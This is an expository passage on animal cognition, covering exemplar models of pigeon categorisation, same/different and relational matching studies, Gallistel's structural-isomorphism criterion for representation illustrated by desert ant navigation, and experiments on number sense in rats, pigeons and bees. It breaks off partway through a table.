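Suppose pictures differ only in greenness and amount of fine texture, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A pigeon remembers two pictures of trees that earned food and two pictures of other scenes that did not. It then sees a picture of a new tree with greenness 7 and texture 6. Let the distance between two pictures be the difference in greenness plus the difference in texture, and let c be 0.5.

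| Remembered picture | Greenness | Texture | Distance from new tree | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, rewarded | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.368 |
| Tree, rewarded | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0.135 |
| Street, unrewarded | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.018 |
| Beach, unrewarded | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.011 |

The rewarded pictures add up to 0.503 and the unrewarded ones to 0.029, so the bird favours pecking by about 17 to 1. It has sorted a picture of a tree it never saw before, although nothing in the calculation refers to trees.

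The model can also handle celery. A stalk with greenness 9 and texture 2 is far from all four memories, and the sums are nearly equal, at 0.057 for pecking and 0.048 against. If the bird has also seen one unrewarded picture of celery, at greenness 9 and texture 3, that memory alone adds 0.607 against pecking, and the bird leaves the new stalk alone. It still favours pecking at the new tree by more than 4 to 1. With several hundred real photographs in memory and many more than two features, such a bird could appear to know a lot about trees.

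Good performance on new pictures shows that the bird has not simply memorised the old slides, but it could still be relying on memory plus resemblance. An animal with only this mechanism would probably pass a test on new photographs of trees, because they tend to look like old ones, and this limits the likelihood ratio in favour of the concept. Bhatt and colleagues trained pigeons on 2,000 pictures without ever repeating one, and the birds averaged 70% over the last ten sessions, but each picture could still have left a trace that helped with the next.

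Researchers disagree about what to conclude. Bhatt and colleagues thought their results showed that pigeons' conceptual abilities were more advanced than people had suspected. Huber, in *Visual Categorization in Pigeons*, suggests that such sorting requires no conceptual abilities and that ordinary theories of associative learning can explain it. Part of the disagreement is again about the word "concept". Psychologists developed the exemplar model to explain how people categorise, so its fit to pigeons does not show that they lack a concept. The fit shows that sorting photographs requires only stored examples and a sense of resemblance. People may sort photographs the same way and also have a concept of a tree, which they show in other ways.

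### Finding the feature

Exemplar models usually assume that the animal compares pictures on many features at once, but pigeons often seem to use far fewer. Lea and Wills cite a study by Troje and colleagues in which pigeons sorted photographs of men's and women's faces, and a single feature, texture, explained most of their sorting. In another study, chickens had to use five equally useful features to sort every item correctly. They quickly learned to use colour and barely used the other four, although birds could learn any of the five when it was the only one that mattered.

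Experimenters cannot easily change one feature of a photograph without changing others, so it is hard to discover which feature a bird is using. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013), in *Categorization of birds, mammals, and chimeras by pigeons*, avoided this problem with black-and-white drawings of animals from nineteenth-century journals and magazines. Five pigeons earned food for pecking at drawings of birds and got nothing for pecking at mammals. They passed the usual test, responding correctly to drawings they had never seen. The experimenters then separated the drawings into parts to find out which features the pigeons were using.

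- They removed the background, and the pigeons still sorted the animals. When they removed the animal and left the background, the pigeons failed with new drawings.
- They put birds' heads on mammals' bodies and mammals' heads on birds' bodies. The pigeons went by the body.
- They gave birds four legs and mammals two, which made little difference.
- They cut familiar animals into head, trunk and rear and shuffled the pieces, and the pigeons carried on. With new animals the pigeons still coped if the pieces lay close together, though not if there were gaps between them.
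- They rotated the animals, and the sorting broke down.

In old engravings, birds tend to perch at an angle and mammals tend to stand level. The long axis of the body was tilted about 44 degrees from the horizontal in the training birds and 17 degrees in the mammals. Cook and colleagues concluded that the pigeons relied mainly on this axis. That also explains why turning the drawings upside down had not hurt the pigeons' performance in earlier work from the same laboratory, since a diagonal body is still diagonal after a 180-degree turn.

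The body's axis did not fully explain how the pigeons sorted the drawings, though. They pecked at about the same rate at a mammal tilted like a bird and a bird lying flat, whereas pigeons relying only on the axis would have pecked at the mammal and ignored the bird. Most of the pigeons also failed with silhouettes and outlines, which keep the axis but lose the detail inside. Overall, the pigeons pecked more at drawings with steeper axes, but any feature that differs between birds and mammals would show that pattern. Within each category, the tilt of the body had almost no relation to how fast the pigeons pecked.

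Even with these reservations, the study shows how little the ordinary transfer test had established. New drawings of birds were tilted like the old ones, so the tilt was still as useful as in training. A pigeon that went by the axis of the body would pass just as easily as one that recognized birds, and the pass would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Distinguishing the two required drawings in which the tilt did not match the kind of animal. Cook and colleagues asked whether, if other picture studies turned out the same way, psychologists had really been studying concept learning for the previous 50 years.

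A second doubt is whether pigeons understand that a picture represents something. John Cerella trained pigeons to pick out Charlie Brown from the other characters in the *Peanuts* cartoons. When he cut up the drawings of Charlie Brown and rearranged the parts, the birds responded as they had to the intact drawings. They also responded to drawings of distorted cubes much as they did to drawings of normal cubes.

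Pigeons do better with pictures of things that matter to them. *Visual recognition by pigeons* describes experiments by Watanabe in which pigeons learned to tell grain from inedible junk, either as real objects passing on a conveyor or as photographs. They transferred the distinction between objects and photographs in both directions. Birds that had learned a random sorting of the same objects could not transfer it. In another experiment, the birds ate unfamiliar red corn that tasted either good or bitter, and afterwards their response to photographs of red corn changed to match the taste.

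The red corn test is more interesting than another hundred slides of trees would be, because the birds applied something they had learned by eating to a picture, and no past reward for pecking at that picture could have taught them to do so. This is a small version of the evidence Allen and Hauser wanted from vervet mothers, which would have had to use what they saw to respond differently to a sound. The birds may still have merely linked redness with a bitter taste, and red photographs of something other than corn would be a good control for this.

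### Why same and different are harder

Pigeons are much worse at some tasks that look easy to people. Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues drew closed curves with a dot either inside or outside. The correct answer depended on where the dot lay relative to the curve, not on either one alone. Pigeons failed to learn to sort 80 of these drawings in 49 sessions. The experimenters then coloured the inside of the curves bright red, darkened the red in steps and finally removed it. After that, the birds could sort new curves to a limited extent.

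Psychologists have studied the relations "same" and "different" more than any others. If the correct response to two apples is "same" and the correct response to an apple and a shoe is "different", an animal can't choose correctly just by recognizing an apple. The exemplar model doesn't help either. Suppose a bird remembers apple-apple and shoe-shoe as "same" and apple-shoe and shoe-apple as "different", and now sees two keys. If a key is 5 units from an apple and 5 from a shoe, the new pair is 10 units from all four remembered pairs. With c at 0.5, each remembered pair contributes 0.0067, so the sums for "same" and "different" are equal and the bird has to guess.

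An animal can still pass such tests without using the concept if the materials allow it. *Generalization within classes* reports that when Greene tried to train pigeons to respond to repetition, they instead learned to spot minute differences between the two copies of each slide. It also reports that pigeons trained on chessboard patterns, some of which were symmetrical, memorized the patterns.

Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright designed their experiments to rule out these alternatives. An animal saw two pictures, one above the other, with a white rectangle beside them. It had to touch or peck the lower picture if the two were the same, and the rectangle if they were different. Training began with 8 pictures, which make 64 pairs, few enough for an animal to memorize easily. After each stage of training, Katz and Wright tested the animal with new pictures, chosen to look unlike the old ones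 and each used only once. They then enlarged the training set and repeated the process, up to 128 pictures for monkeys and 1,024 for pigeons.

Accuracy on new pictures rose with the size of the training set. Rhesus and capuchin monkeys did as well on new pictures as on old ones after training with 128 pictures, and pigeons did after training with 256. Katz and Wright call this full transfer and regard anything less as inconclusive. If an animal scores 90% on old pictures and 70% on new ones, it may be using the relation some of the time and resemblance the rest, or resemblance all the time.

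Full transfer at this scale is good evidence that the animals were not relying on memorized pairs or on resemblance between old and new pictures. A set of 256 pictures makes 65,280 different pairs, and at 50 "different" trials per session a pigeon would need more than 1,300 sessions to see each pair once. Katz and Wright also asked people to rate how similar the test pictures were to the training pictures, and the ratings had little or no relation to how well the animals did. That check assumes that pigeons and people find roughly the same things similar, which seems fair for photographs of objects but is not certain.

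The early stages show that an animal can fail a transfer test and still be able to learn the concept. An experimenter who stopped at 8 pictures would have concluded that pigeons cannot learn same and different, as several psychologists had believed. Eight pictures make only 64 pairs, which a pigeon can memorize, but memorizing them does not help with a new pair. Comparing the two pictures becomes the easier way to earn food only when the training set has many more pictures.

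### Responding to variety

Edward Wasserman and Michael Young trained pigeons to distinguish displays of 16 identical small icons from displays of 16 different ones. The pigeons learned to do this and could also do it with new icons. When shown mixtures, they gradually made fewer "different" responses as the number of different icons fell, as though they were judging how varied the display was.

The standard measure of variety is entropy, from information theory. Each type of icon in a display contributes −p × log₂ p, where p is the fraction of the icons that are of that type, and the entropy is the sum of these contributions. It is 0 when all the icons match and rises as they become more varied. Suppose a pigeon responds "different" when the entropy is above 2.

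| Display | Entropy | Are they all the same? | Pigeon's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 | Yes | Same |
| 15 identical icons and 1 odd one | 0.34 | No | Same |
| 8 identical icons and 8 unique ones | 2.5 | No | Different |
| 16 different icons | 4 | No | Different |
| 2 identical icons | 0 | Yes | Same |
| 2 different icons | 1 | No | Same |

This pigeon would pass the original test perfectly with any icons, but would then call two different icons the same. Real pigeons trained on the large displays did that in one experiment and performed at chance in another. They had succeeded fully with new icons while still relying on a shortcut. Young and Wasserman later found that a minority of college students also responded to the degree of variety rather than to whether all the icons matched.

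Katz and Wright take this as a reason to use only two pictures, because a pair leaves little room for an overall impression of variety. Pairs do rule out some cues, such as one icon standing out from a uniform crowd. But two identical pictures still have an entropy of 0 and two different ones an entropy of 1, so a bird trained on pairs could sort every new pair correctly by putting the line between "same" and "different" at 0.5.

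The same difficulty is more striking in honeybees, because few people expect an insect with about a million neurons to have abstract concepts. In *The Concepts of 'Sameness' and 'Difference' in an Insect* (2001), Martin Giurfa and colleagues describe training bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze. Each bee passed a coloured disc at the entrance and then chose between two arms, one marked with the same colour and one with another. Bees that had learned to pick the matching colour also picked the matching pattern when the experimenters replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes. Bees trained to match smells could also match colours. Other bees learned to choose the arm that did not match.

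Resemblance between the items can't easily explain the transfer from smells to colours, since the smell of lemon is not like blue or yellow. But a bee may need only a sense of familiarity. It responds less strongly to a stimulus it has just passed, and it can learn to fly towards or away from whichever stimulus produces the weaker response. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues built a computer model of the bee brain that worked on this principle, and it learned both tasks about as well as real bees did. The model shows that such a mechanism would be sufficient, though not that bees use it.

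### Is comparing enough?

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli make the general case against crediting animals with a concept of sameness. They accept that many species can flexibly compare things they perceive. But they claim that an animal can pass a same/different test by estimating how much the items in front of it vary and learning one response for low variation and another for high, without representing sameness as a relation between two things. In their view, only humans go beyond perceived similarity to think about relations as such, including ones that don't depend on how things look, such as being somebody's aunt.

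Psychologists had hoped to settle this with a harder test called relational matching. The animal sees a sample pair, such as two apples, and has to choose between two other pairs, such as two keys or a cup and a shoe. The keys are correct because they match each other, as the apples do, even though the sample shares no objects with either choice. If the sample is a hat and a spoon, the cup and shoe are correct. Penn and colleagues replied that an animal can pass even this test just by estimating variety and choosing the pair whose variety is closest to the sample's. Experiments on two baboons by Joël Fagot, Wasserman and Young partly support this reply. The baboons learned relational matching with displays of 16 icons, but their accuracy fell when the displays had fewer.

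Since then, other animals have passed with only two items per display. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical cards, chose correctly in relational matching without training on it. The result makes it less likely that success depends on large displays or long practice. It does not answer the central objection, because even with two items on each card, an animal could choose correctly by matching low variety with low variety.

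A grey parrot named Alex is a better counterexample. Irene Pepperberg showed him two objects and asked what was the same or what was different about them, and he answered with the English words for colour, shape or material. He also learned to say "none" when nothing was the same or nothing was different. A single estimate of variety could not produce these answers, because a red square and a red triangle vary about as much as a red square and a blue square. Alex would have needed to compare each property separately and report which one matched, which is much closer to what people do. The weakness of the evidence is that it comes from one bird who spent years in conversation with people. He may have responded to unintended cues, as the horse Clever Hans did, although Pepperberg took precautions against this.

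It is also unclear how damaging the objection is. With the bird drawings, the tilt of the body was plainly a shortcut, because being a bird has nothing to do with leaning. But two pictures have no variety between them exactly when they look the same, so an animal that responds to variety is responding to something the concept is about. Wasserman and Young have suggested that the human concept may have grown out of this ability. Penn and colleagues seem right that an animal with only this ability has less than the human concept of sameness. It is less clear that the animal has no concept of sameness at all, and that disagreement is partly about what the word "concept" means.

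Work with chimpanzees hints that learning symbols makes the difference. Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen studied chimpanzees that had learned to choose one plastic token for pairs of identical objects and another for pairs of different ones. These chimpanzees passed relational matching without being trained on it, while chimpanzees without such tokens have generally failed. Zentall and colleagues, who otherwise defend a wide range of concepts in animals, accept that apes trained with symbols may handle relations between relations by a different process from other animals. Tokens may help by letting an object stand for a relation. If a pair of apples and a pair of keys remind the chimpanzee of the same token, it can match token to token, a simpler kind of matching that bees can do with colours.

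## Gallistel's criterion that the animal must compute with what it represents

The plastic tokens that helped chimpanzees match one pair to another were labels for "same" and "different". Charles Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, thinks that to represent number, an animal must calculate with its labels for numbers as well as have them. He set out this view in a 1989 review of research on animal cognition and in his book *The Organization of Learning* (1990). He took his definition of "representation" from mathematics.

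### A match of structure that the animal uses

Gallistel's model was the geometry of Descartes, who gave every point on a plane a pair of numbers and every line an equation. The lines y = x + 1 and y = 5 − x cross at x = 2 and y = 3, which you can find either by drawing the lines or by solving the two equations together. The parallel lines y = x + 1 and y = x + 3 never meet, and no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. In general, two lines intersect exactly when their equations share a solution, so you can answer questions about lines with algebra.

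Mathematicians call such a match of structure an isomorphism. Each thing in one system has a counterpart in the other, and operations on the counterparts mirror relations between the things:

counterpart of (a combined with b) = (counterpart of a) ∗ (counterpart of b)

The operation written as ∗ can be different from the one it mirrors. A slide rule marks each number at a distance from the end equal to its logarithm. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, a person who lays two lengths end to end multiplies the numbers. A brain might likewise multiply by a process that doesn't look like multiplication.

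Gallistel says that an animal represents some aspect of the world when there is a functioning isomorphism between that aspect and processes in its brain. This takes three things:

- Something in the brain varies systematically with the aspect of the world.
- The brain combines these internal quantities in ways that mirror relations in the world.
- The results guide what the animal does, and its behaviour suits the world because the structures match.

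*The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* (Knoll, 2015) repeats an example from Gallistel's book. Suppose the firing rate of one neuron varies with an animal's speed along the north–south axis, and the rate of another with its speed along the east–west axis. Together the two rates represent the animal's velocity. If the brain also adds up each speed over time, it has the animal's position. An animal that moves north at 0.2 metres per second for 100 seconds ends up 20 metres further north, and the accumulated signal grows in proportion to that distance.

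### Jerseys and distances

Gallistel calls an internal state a nominal representation if it only labels something and enters into no further computation. Numbers on athletes' jerseys work the same way. They identify players, but adding 10 and 7 reveals nothing about player 17.

Gallistel thought that under some proposed explanations of how animals deal with number, they represent it in name only. An example would be a bird whose brain has a detector that becomes active whenever three things are in view, whether they are dots or seeds. The bird could learn to peck when the detector is active, and it would pass a transfer test with new items. But if the detector only triggers pecking, the bird makes no use of the fact that three is more than two, or that two and one make three.

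Researchers have since found neurons that respond to number. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (2020) describes cells in the crow's forebrain that respond most strongly to particular numbers. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded from single cells in a visual area while pigeons matched displays by their number of items. A cell that fires most for three items and somewhat less for four carries more information than the number on a jersey, since its response reflects which numbers are neighbours. But a matching task only requires the bird to tell whether two numbers are the same. Testing whether a bird uses their order would require a task in which order matters.

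Measurement theory studies what we can learn about things from the numbers assigned to them. We can use it to grade the cases between numbers that only label, like those on jerseys, and numbers that support full arithmetic. An operation on the numbers is valid if its result reflects a fact about the things they measure.

| Numbers | Valid operations |
|---|---|
| On jerseys | Telling same from different |
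| For places in a race | Also putting in order |
| For temperature in Celsius | Also comparing differences |
| For distance in metres | Also adding and taking ratios |

The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. The 2 to 1 ratio between 20°C and 10°C becomes 1.36 to 1 in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Equal differences stay equal, since the steps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are also the same size in Fahrenheit. Ratios of length don't depend on the unit, so a path of 20 metres is twice as long as one of 10 metres in any unit.

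For Gallistel, a representation is richer the more of these operations the brain itself performs on it. It is not enough that a scientist could perform them. A neuroscientist can use a laptop to add up the firing rates of a crow's neurons, but this is no evidence that the crow adds.

### The ant's way home

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* leaves its nest to look for dead insects and winds about until it finds one. Then it runs almost straight back to the nest entrance, a small hole in the ground, often with no landmark. It gets its direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and it measures distance mainly by its own steps.

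Suppose an ant's outward trip has three legs, measured in metres to the east and north. A negative number means west or south.

| Leg | East | North | Position so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | (10, 30) |
| 2 | 30 | −10 | (40, 20) |
| 3 | −10 | 20 | (30, 40) |

Each leg is a vector, a quantity with a length and a direction, and the sum of the three is (30, 40). The ant has walked about 86 metres, but it is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres from the nest. To go straight home, it has to reverse the sum and follow the line that takes it 30 metres west and 40 metres south. It has never walked that line before, so it can't be repeating a route or retracing its steps.

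To check that the ant follows the calculated course, an experimenter can catch it at the food and carry it 100 metres east. An ant that could see or smell its nest would head for it. An ant that relies on the sum should run 30 metres west and 40 metres south, and end up 100 metres east of the nest. Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan reported in 1981 that ants they had carried to unfamiliar ground ran in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have brought them home from the place of capture, then began to search in widening loops.

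In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf altered one of the quantities that go into the sum. They let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts of pig bristle and shortened others' to stumps. On the way home, the ants on stilts went about 15 metres before they started to search for the nest, and the ants on stumps went about 6. Both groups seem to have taken the right number of steps for their old legs. When the ants later made the whole trip on their altered legs, they judged the distance correctly again.

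So the ant meets all three parts of the definition. The match is only approximate, because ants that have to walk an L-shaped path make systematic errors in their homeward direction. Any process qualifies if it combines the steps in a way that corresponds closely enough to how movements add up on the ground, so the ant's brain need not use east and north as its axes.

### What this means for number

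Gallistel's criterion for number has two parts. The animal must represent numerosity, the number of items in a set, apart from the items themselves, and its brain must operate on these representations in ways isomorphic to arithmetic.

The animal's representation of three would have to transfer across items, so that three flashes, three tones and three seeds all produce the same internal state, or at least states that the brain treats as equal. Otherwise the animal may be responding to brightness, duration or the total area of the food. The animal would also have to do arithmetic with these states. For example, the states for two and three would have to combine to give the state for five, and the animal's behaviour would have to depend on the result.

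In 1993 Gallistel used this division to separate categories from concepts. An animal that can sort sets by how many things they contain has numerical categories, but it has a concept of number only if it also computes with them. He drew on the modern mathematical view that a number is whatever plays the right part in a system of operations. Mathematicians accept −2 as a number because they can add it, subtract it and multiply by it, even though no set contains −2 things. Peacocke similarly identified the concept "and" by the inferences that go with it.

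This criterion leads to tests that an animal should fail if it can only label numbers. Suppose a pigeon has a separate label for every number from one to ten, and an experimenter rewards it for choosing the total of two sets. The labels don't help it find the total, because nothing about the labels for two and three connects them to the label for five. It could still memorise the answers, since there are only 15 sums of two numbers from one to five and pigeons have memorised hundreds of slides. So the experimenter has to use sums that the pigeon hasn't practised. The experiments on number address whether any animal passes such tests. The ant faces a new sum on nearly every trip, which is one reason its success is so convincing.

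### Bacteria and plants

Isomorphisms are easy to find if nothing has to use them. The members of any two collections of the same size can be paired one to one, and every relation among the members of one then has a counterpart among the members of the other. A bucket of sand has enough grains to match every step of an ant's journey this way. Gallistel's definition excludes the bucket because no process in the sand set up the match, combines the grains according to it, or uses the result to guide anything.

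Knoll's objection is harder to answer. He accepts that matches of structure help to explain how animals find their way, but he thinks calling them representations adds nothing. The philosopher Robert Cummins, whose account is similar to Gallistel's, imagined an archaeologist who digs up an old machine and discovers that its states correspond to numbers and their sums. Knoll replies that this discovery explains why somebody built the machine. The archaeologist already had to know how the machine works to make the discovery, and an animal has no builder whose purposes need explaining.

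Gallistel can accept most of this, because by his definition a representation is simply a structural match that the animal uses. He could add that someone who knows about the match can predict where an ant will start searching after any outward path and any displacement, without knowing anything about its neurons.

Knoll also points out that on Cummins's account, certain bacteria may represent the oxygen in their water. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, and they reach water with less oxygen by swimming along it. The requirement to compute is useful here. The bacterium doesn't combine its state with any other, so the state is at best a nominal representation.

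Plants are a harder case for Gallistel. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) argues that even plants have internal models that share the structure of something outside them, so such models cannot be what is special about minds. In the same year, Antonio Scialdone and other biologists described how the small weed *Arabidopsis* rations its starch. It stores starch by day and uses it at a steady rate at night, so that almost all of it is gone by dawn. For example, a plant with 96 units at dusk and 12 hours until dawn uses 8 an hour. If experimenters switch off the lights four hours early, when it has 64 units to last 16 hours, it slows down at once to about 4 an hour. The biologists concluded that the plant divides its starch by the time left until dawn, and they proposed a chemical mechanism that could do this.

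By Gallistel's definition, it is hard to deny that the plant represents an amount and a time and computes with both. It fails his test for number because starch is not a set of items. The Venus flytrap keeps a sort of count, closing after two touches and starting to make digestive enzymes after about five, but it only responds at these thresholds and does no arithmetic with the count. The definition would still allow a plant that both counted and did arithmetic with the count, though few people would say that such a plant had a concept of number. If they are right, computing with a quantity is not enough to have a concept of it, although it may well be necessary.

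### Burge's objection

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks Gallistel's definition of representation, like several others, covers processes that are not representation in any psychological sense. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he distinguishes perception from the mere registration of information by the senses, a difference he thinks these definitions miss. A state registers information if it varies reliably with something outside the animal, and such a state can be very useful to the animal. A perception can also be accurate or inaccurate.

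According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge thinks representation first appears in perception, which human adults share with infants and many animals. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, adds that on this view a creature can perceive an object as having some property without having language or knowing what makes something an object of that kind.

Burge's main evidence for perception is perceptual constancy. When a dog runs away from you, its image on your retina shrinks, but the dog still looks the same size. Your visual system has separated the dog's size from the changing image. Burge thinks that explanations of such abilities must mention accuracy, whereas explanations of mere registration need not. One might explain the ant's homing entirely by signals from its legs and eyes and what its brain does with them.

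The displaced ant gives Gallistel a good reply. It seems to be wrong about where its nest is, and we can calculate how wrong from the structure of the match. An ant carried from (30, 40) to (130, 40) would need to go 130 metres west and 40 south to get home, but its internal total is 100 metres short. The ants on stilts were wrong in the same way about how far they had come.

Burge could answer that the ant's system has merely failed to do what evolution selected it for, getting the ant home. He argues that such a failure is different from inaccuracy. For example, a rabbit that bolts at every rustle may be mistaken 99 times in 100, but its alarm system is working as it should, because the one time it is right saves the rabbit's life. Vicente examines Burge's three arguments that biological function cannot explain representation and finds none convincing.

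There is also a reply to the rabbit example that suits Gallistel particularly well. Suppose the rabbit's brain estimates the chance of a fox at 0.01, and staying when there is a fox would be 1,000 times as harmful as a needless run. The expected harm of staying is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 1 for running. The rabbit should therefore run every time, even though its low estimate is accurate. The apparent conflict between accuracy and usefulness came from treating running as a claim that there was a fox. This reply helps only with animals that compute with such estimates, and a simple reflex would produce the same behaviour.

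Burge's own standard is also open to challenge. He holds that a frog which snaps at a small metal pellet has mistaken it for a fly, because frogs have needed to catch flies. Knoll objects that the frog will snap at anything that affects its eye in the right way, and that calling some of these snaps mistakes does not help us predict anything new.

### One calculation, one purpose

Even if the ant does represent its position, it may be able to do very little with it. The ant uses the total of its movements to steer, and nobody has shown that it can use that total to solve a different kind of problem. An animal could add up its own movements perfectly and still be unable to add seeds. This falls far short of Evans's generality constraint, under which a girl who can think that the shop is 50 metres away can also think that the tree is 50 metres tall.

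The ant's total is also closed to most other information. A person carried 100 metres while blindfolded would know that her earlier reckoning was out of date, even if she didn't know where she was, but the displaced ant runs its old course. Knoll thinks whether a process is open to other information matters more than whether it computes. In his view, scientists can explain closed processes as computation without mentioning what the states are about, and need to mention it only when whatever else the creature knows can revise the process.

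Gallistel's best answer is that an animal can combine quantities from separate systems. For example, it can divide the amount of food it found by the time it spent. A patch that gave 12 seeds in 4 minutes yielded 3 a minute, and a patch that gave 10 seeds in 2 minutes yielded 5, so the second is better although it gave less food. An animal that compares these rates has combined a count with a duration, and the result is useful in places it has never visited.

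Gallistel's recent work goes much further. *Numbers and brains* (Gallistel, 2017) argues that the representation of both countable and continuous quantities is ancient and widespread in animal brains. Because numbers are the natural way to represent such quantities, he suggests that in brains it may be "numbers all the way down". He evidently still holds this view, since he published a chapter called *It's number all the way down* in 2025. If he is right, distances, durations and counts share a common format and can enter into the same calculations. That would give animals generality among quantities, but it would not by itself give them the ability to recombine thoughts about other things, which Evans required.

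Gallistel also has a controversial view about where the brain stores numbers. Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores memories by changing the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023) summarises his objection that memory holds facts such as distances and amounts, and that associations between events cannot capture a numerical value. The ant has to store its total, fetch it, add the latest step and store the new total. Gallistel argues that this takes a memory that the brain can write to and read from at a definite address, as in a computer, and he suspects that the numbers are stored in molecules inside single cells.

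*Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* accepts that something like this must be true of sophisticated thinking, but denies that the ant needs such a memory. It defends models built from networks of simple connected units. Gallistel's criterion does not depend on which side is right about the ant. It requires the brain's operations to mirror those of arithmetic and to guide behaviour, and a network of ordinary synapses that added up the ant's steps would meet that requirement as well as a molecule would.

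## Whether animals have a concept of number

By Gallistel's criterion, an animal has a concept of number if it represents how many items there are, regardless of what the items are, and calculates with these representations. An animal that can't tell one number from another meets neither condition.

### Rats that press and pigeons that peck

In 1971 John Platt and David Johnson made rats press a lever a required number of times, ranging from 4 to 24, before going to a food tray. A rat that went to the tray too early had to start again. The rats' usual number of presses rose with the requirement, and their errors grew with it.

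Pigeons can keep track of larger numbers. Mark Rilling and Colin McDiarmid had pigeons peck one key a number of times and then choose between two others. Choosing one was rewarded if the bird had made 50 pecks, and choosing the other was rewarded if it had made a smaller number. The birds chose correctly about 70% of the time when the smaller number was 45, and close to 90% when it was 40.

A simple model fits both figures. Suppose a pigeon's sense of a number varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 14% of that number. If the bird compares two such estimates and its errors follow a bell curve, then

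P(correct) = Φ(difference between the numbers / √(sd₁² + sd₂²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For 40 and 50 the standard deviations are 5.6 and 7, and the bird should be right 87% of the time. For 45 and 50 it should be right 70% of the time. Only the ratio matters in this model, so the bird should also tell 8 from 10 with 87% accuracy.

This dependence on ratio is called Weber's law, and it also holds for loudness, weight and duration. Psychologists call whatever produces this pattern in judgments of number the approximate number system, or the number sense. Human adults show the same pattern when they have no time to count.

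A run of 50 pecks takes longer than a run of 40, so a bird might be judging time rather than number. In 1962 Francis Mechner and L. Guevrekian tested this in rats by making them hungrier. The hungrier rats pressed faster but made about the same number of presses. If they had been timing themselves, they would have made more.

### Sounds, lights and touches

Warren Meck and Russell Church (1983) separated number from time more thoroughly. They trained rats to press one lever after two pulses of noise that lasted 2 seconds in all, and another after eight pulses that lasted 8 seconds. The rats could have learned this from either the number of pulses or their total duration. When Meck and Church then kept the duration at 4 seconds and varied the number of pulses, the rats chose by number. When the number stayed at four and the duration varied, the rats chose by duration, so they had kept track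 of both.

The rats also applied what they had learned about noises to pulses they felt on the skin. In a later experiment, Church and Meck taught rats to press one lever after two sounds or two flashes of light, and another after four of either. When they then presented two sounds together with two flashes, the rats pressed the lever for four. If the rats had only learned separate responses to sounds and to lights, they would have pressed the lever for two, because that was the correct response to each signal alone.

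Rats' transfer of a number discrimination from sounds to lights would be good evidence of a sense of number apart from the items counted if it were easy to repeat. But Hank Davis and Melody Albert reported in 1987 that rats trained to tell three bursts of noise from two or four did not transfer this to flashes of light. Rats may be able to treat sounds and lights as the same sort of item but not do so readily.

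Chimpanzees have learned number labels that they can apply to new kinds of item. Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught a chimpanzee named Ai to touch the digit that matched a number of objects, and she could then do the same with objects that weren't used in training. Human newborns, who have no number labels, also responded to number across different kinds of item. After hearing sequences with a certain number of sounds, they looked at pictures for different lengths of time depending on whether the number of items matched.

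### Cues that go with number

Experimenters cannot show an animal number by itself, because nine dots on a screen also have a total area, an average size and a spacing. A set with more dots covers more of the screen unless its dots are smaller. Most experimenters therefore vary these cues between trials, so that no single cue gives the right answer on every trial. Tali Leibovich, Titia Gebuis and other critics reply that an animal could still switch between cues.

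In *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, Clarke and Beck accept that animals could pass number tests by combining or switching between non-numerical cues. But they think this is a serious rival explanation only if someone can specify a rule for doing so that would explain the results of many different experiments, which the critics have not done. They compare number with depth. People use several cues to judge how far away things are, including the difference between the images in their two eyes, yet they still perceive depth.

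Clarke and Beck also describe an experiment in which people judged that there were fewer items when thin lines joined pairs of dots into dumbbells. Small gaps in the lines greatly reduced the effect, although they hardly changed the area or density of the display. This suggests that people were responding to the number of separate objects. It would be useful to have the same result from the animals whose abilities are in dispute.

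Sometimes a single cue other than number is enough to explain an animal's success. Joshua Plotnik and colleagues let elephants smell two covered buckets of sunflower seeds, and the elephants tended to choose the bucket with more seeds. Their accuracy depended on the ratio of the two quantities, as Weber's law predicts. Clarke and Beck point out that more seeds would presumably smell stronger. Smell perception also follows Weber's law, so the pattern of errors could not show that the elephants were responding to number.

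Researchers dispute whether honeybees respond to number or to other visual features that vary with it. In 2018 Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained bees to fly to whichever of two cards had fewer shapes on it. The bees then chose a blank card over cards with shapes, as if they understood that zero is less than one. In 2021 HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues trained bees on similar cards, then tested them with patterns in which the number of shapes conflicted with other visual features, and found that the bees had learned the other features. A simple network model with no way of representing number also learned the task.

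MaBouDi's result is a serious problem for experiments that use such cards, but other evidence about bees does not depend on cards. Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan trained bees to find food in a tunnel after passing a certain number of landmarks. When they changed the distances between the landmarks, the bees still looked for food after the right number of landmarks, up to about four. The bees passed the landmarks one at a time, so they could not have relied on the total area or edge length in a picture.

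### Halfway between two and eight

Gallistel's second requirement is that the animal calculate. Meck and Church's rats provided a clue, because they switched from one lever to the other at about 4. That is the geometric midpoint of 2 and 8, √(2 × 8), rather than the arithmetic midpoint, 5, since 4 is twice 2 and 8 is twice 4.

Two explanations fit this result. The rats might represent numbers on a linear scale, where each extra item adds the same amount, and compare them by ratio. Or they might represent numbers on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds the same amount, and compare them by difference.

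| How the rat compares | With 2 and 8, at 4 | With 2 and 8, at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences on a linear scale | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
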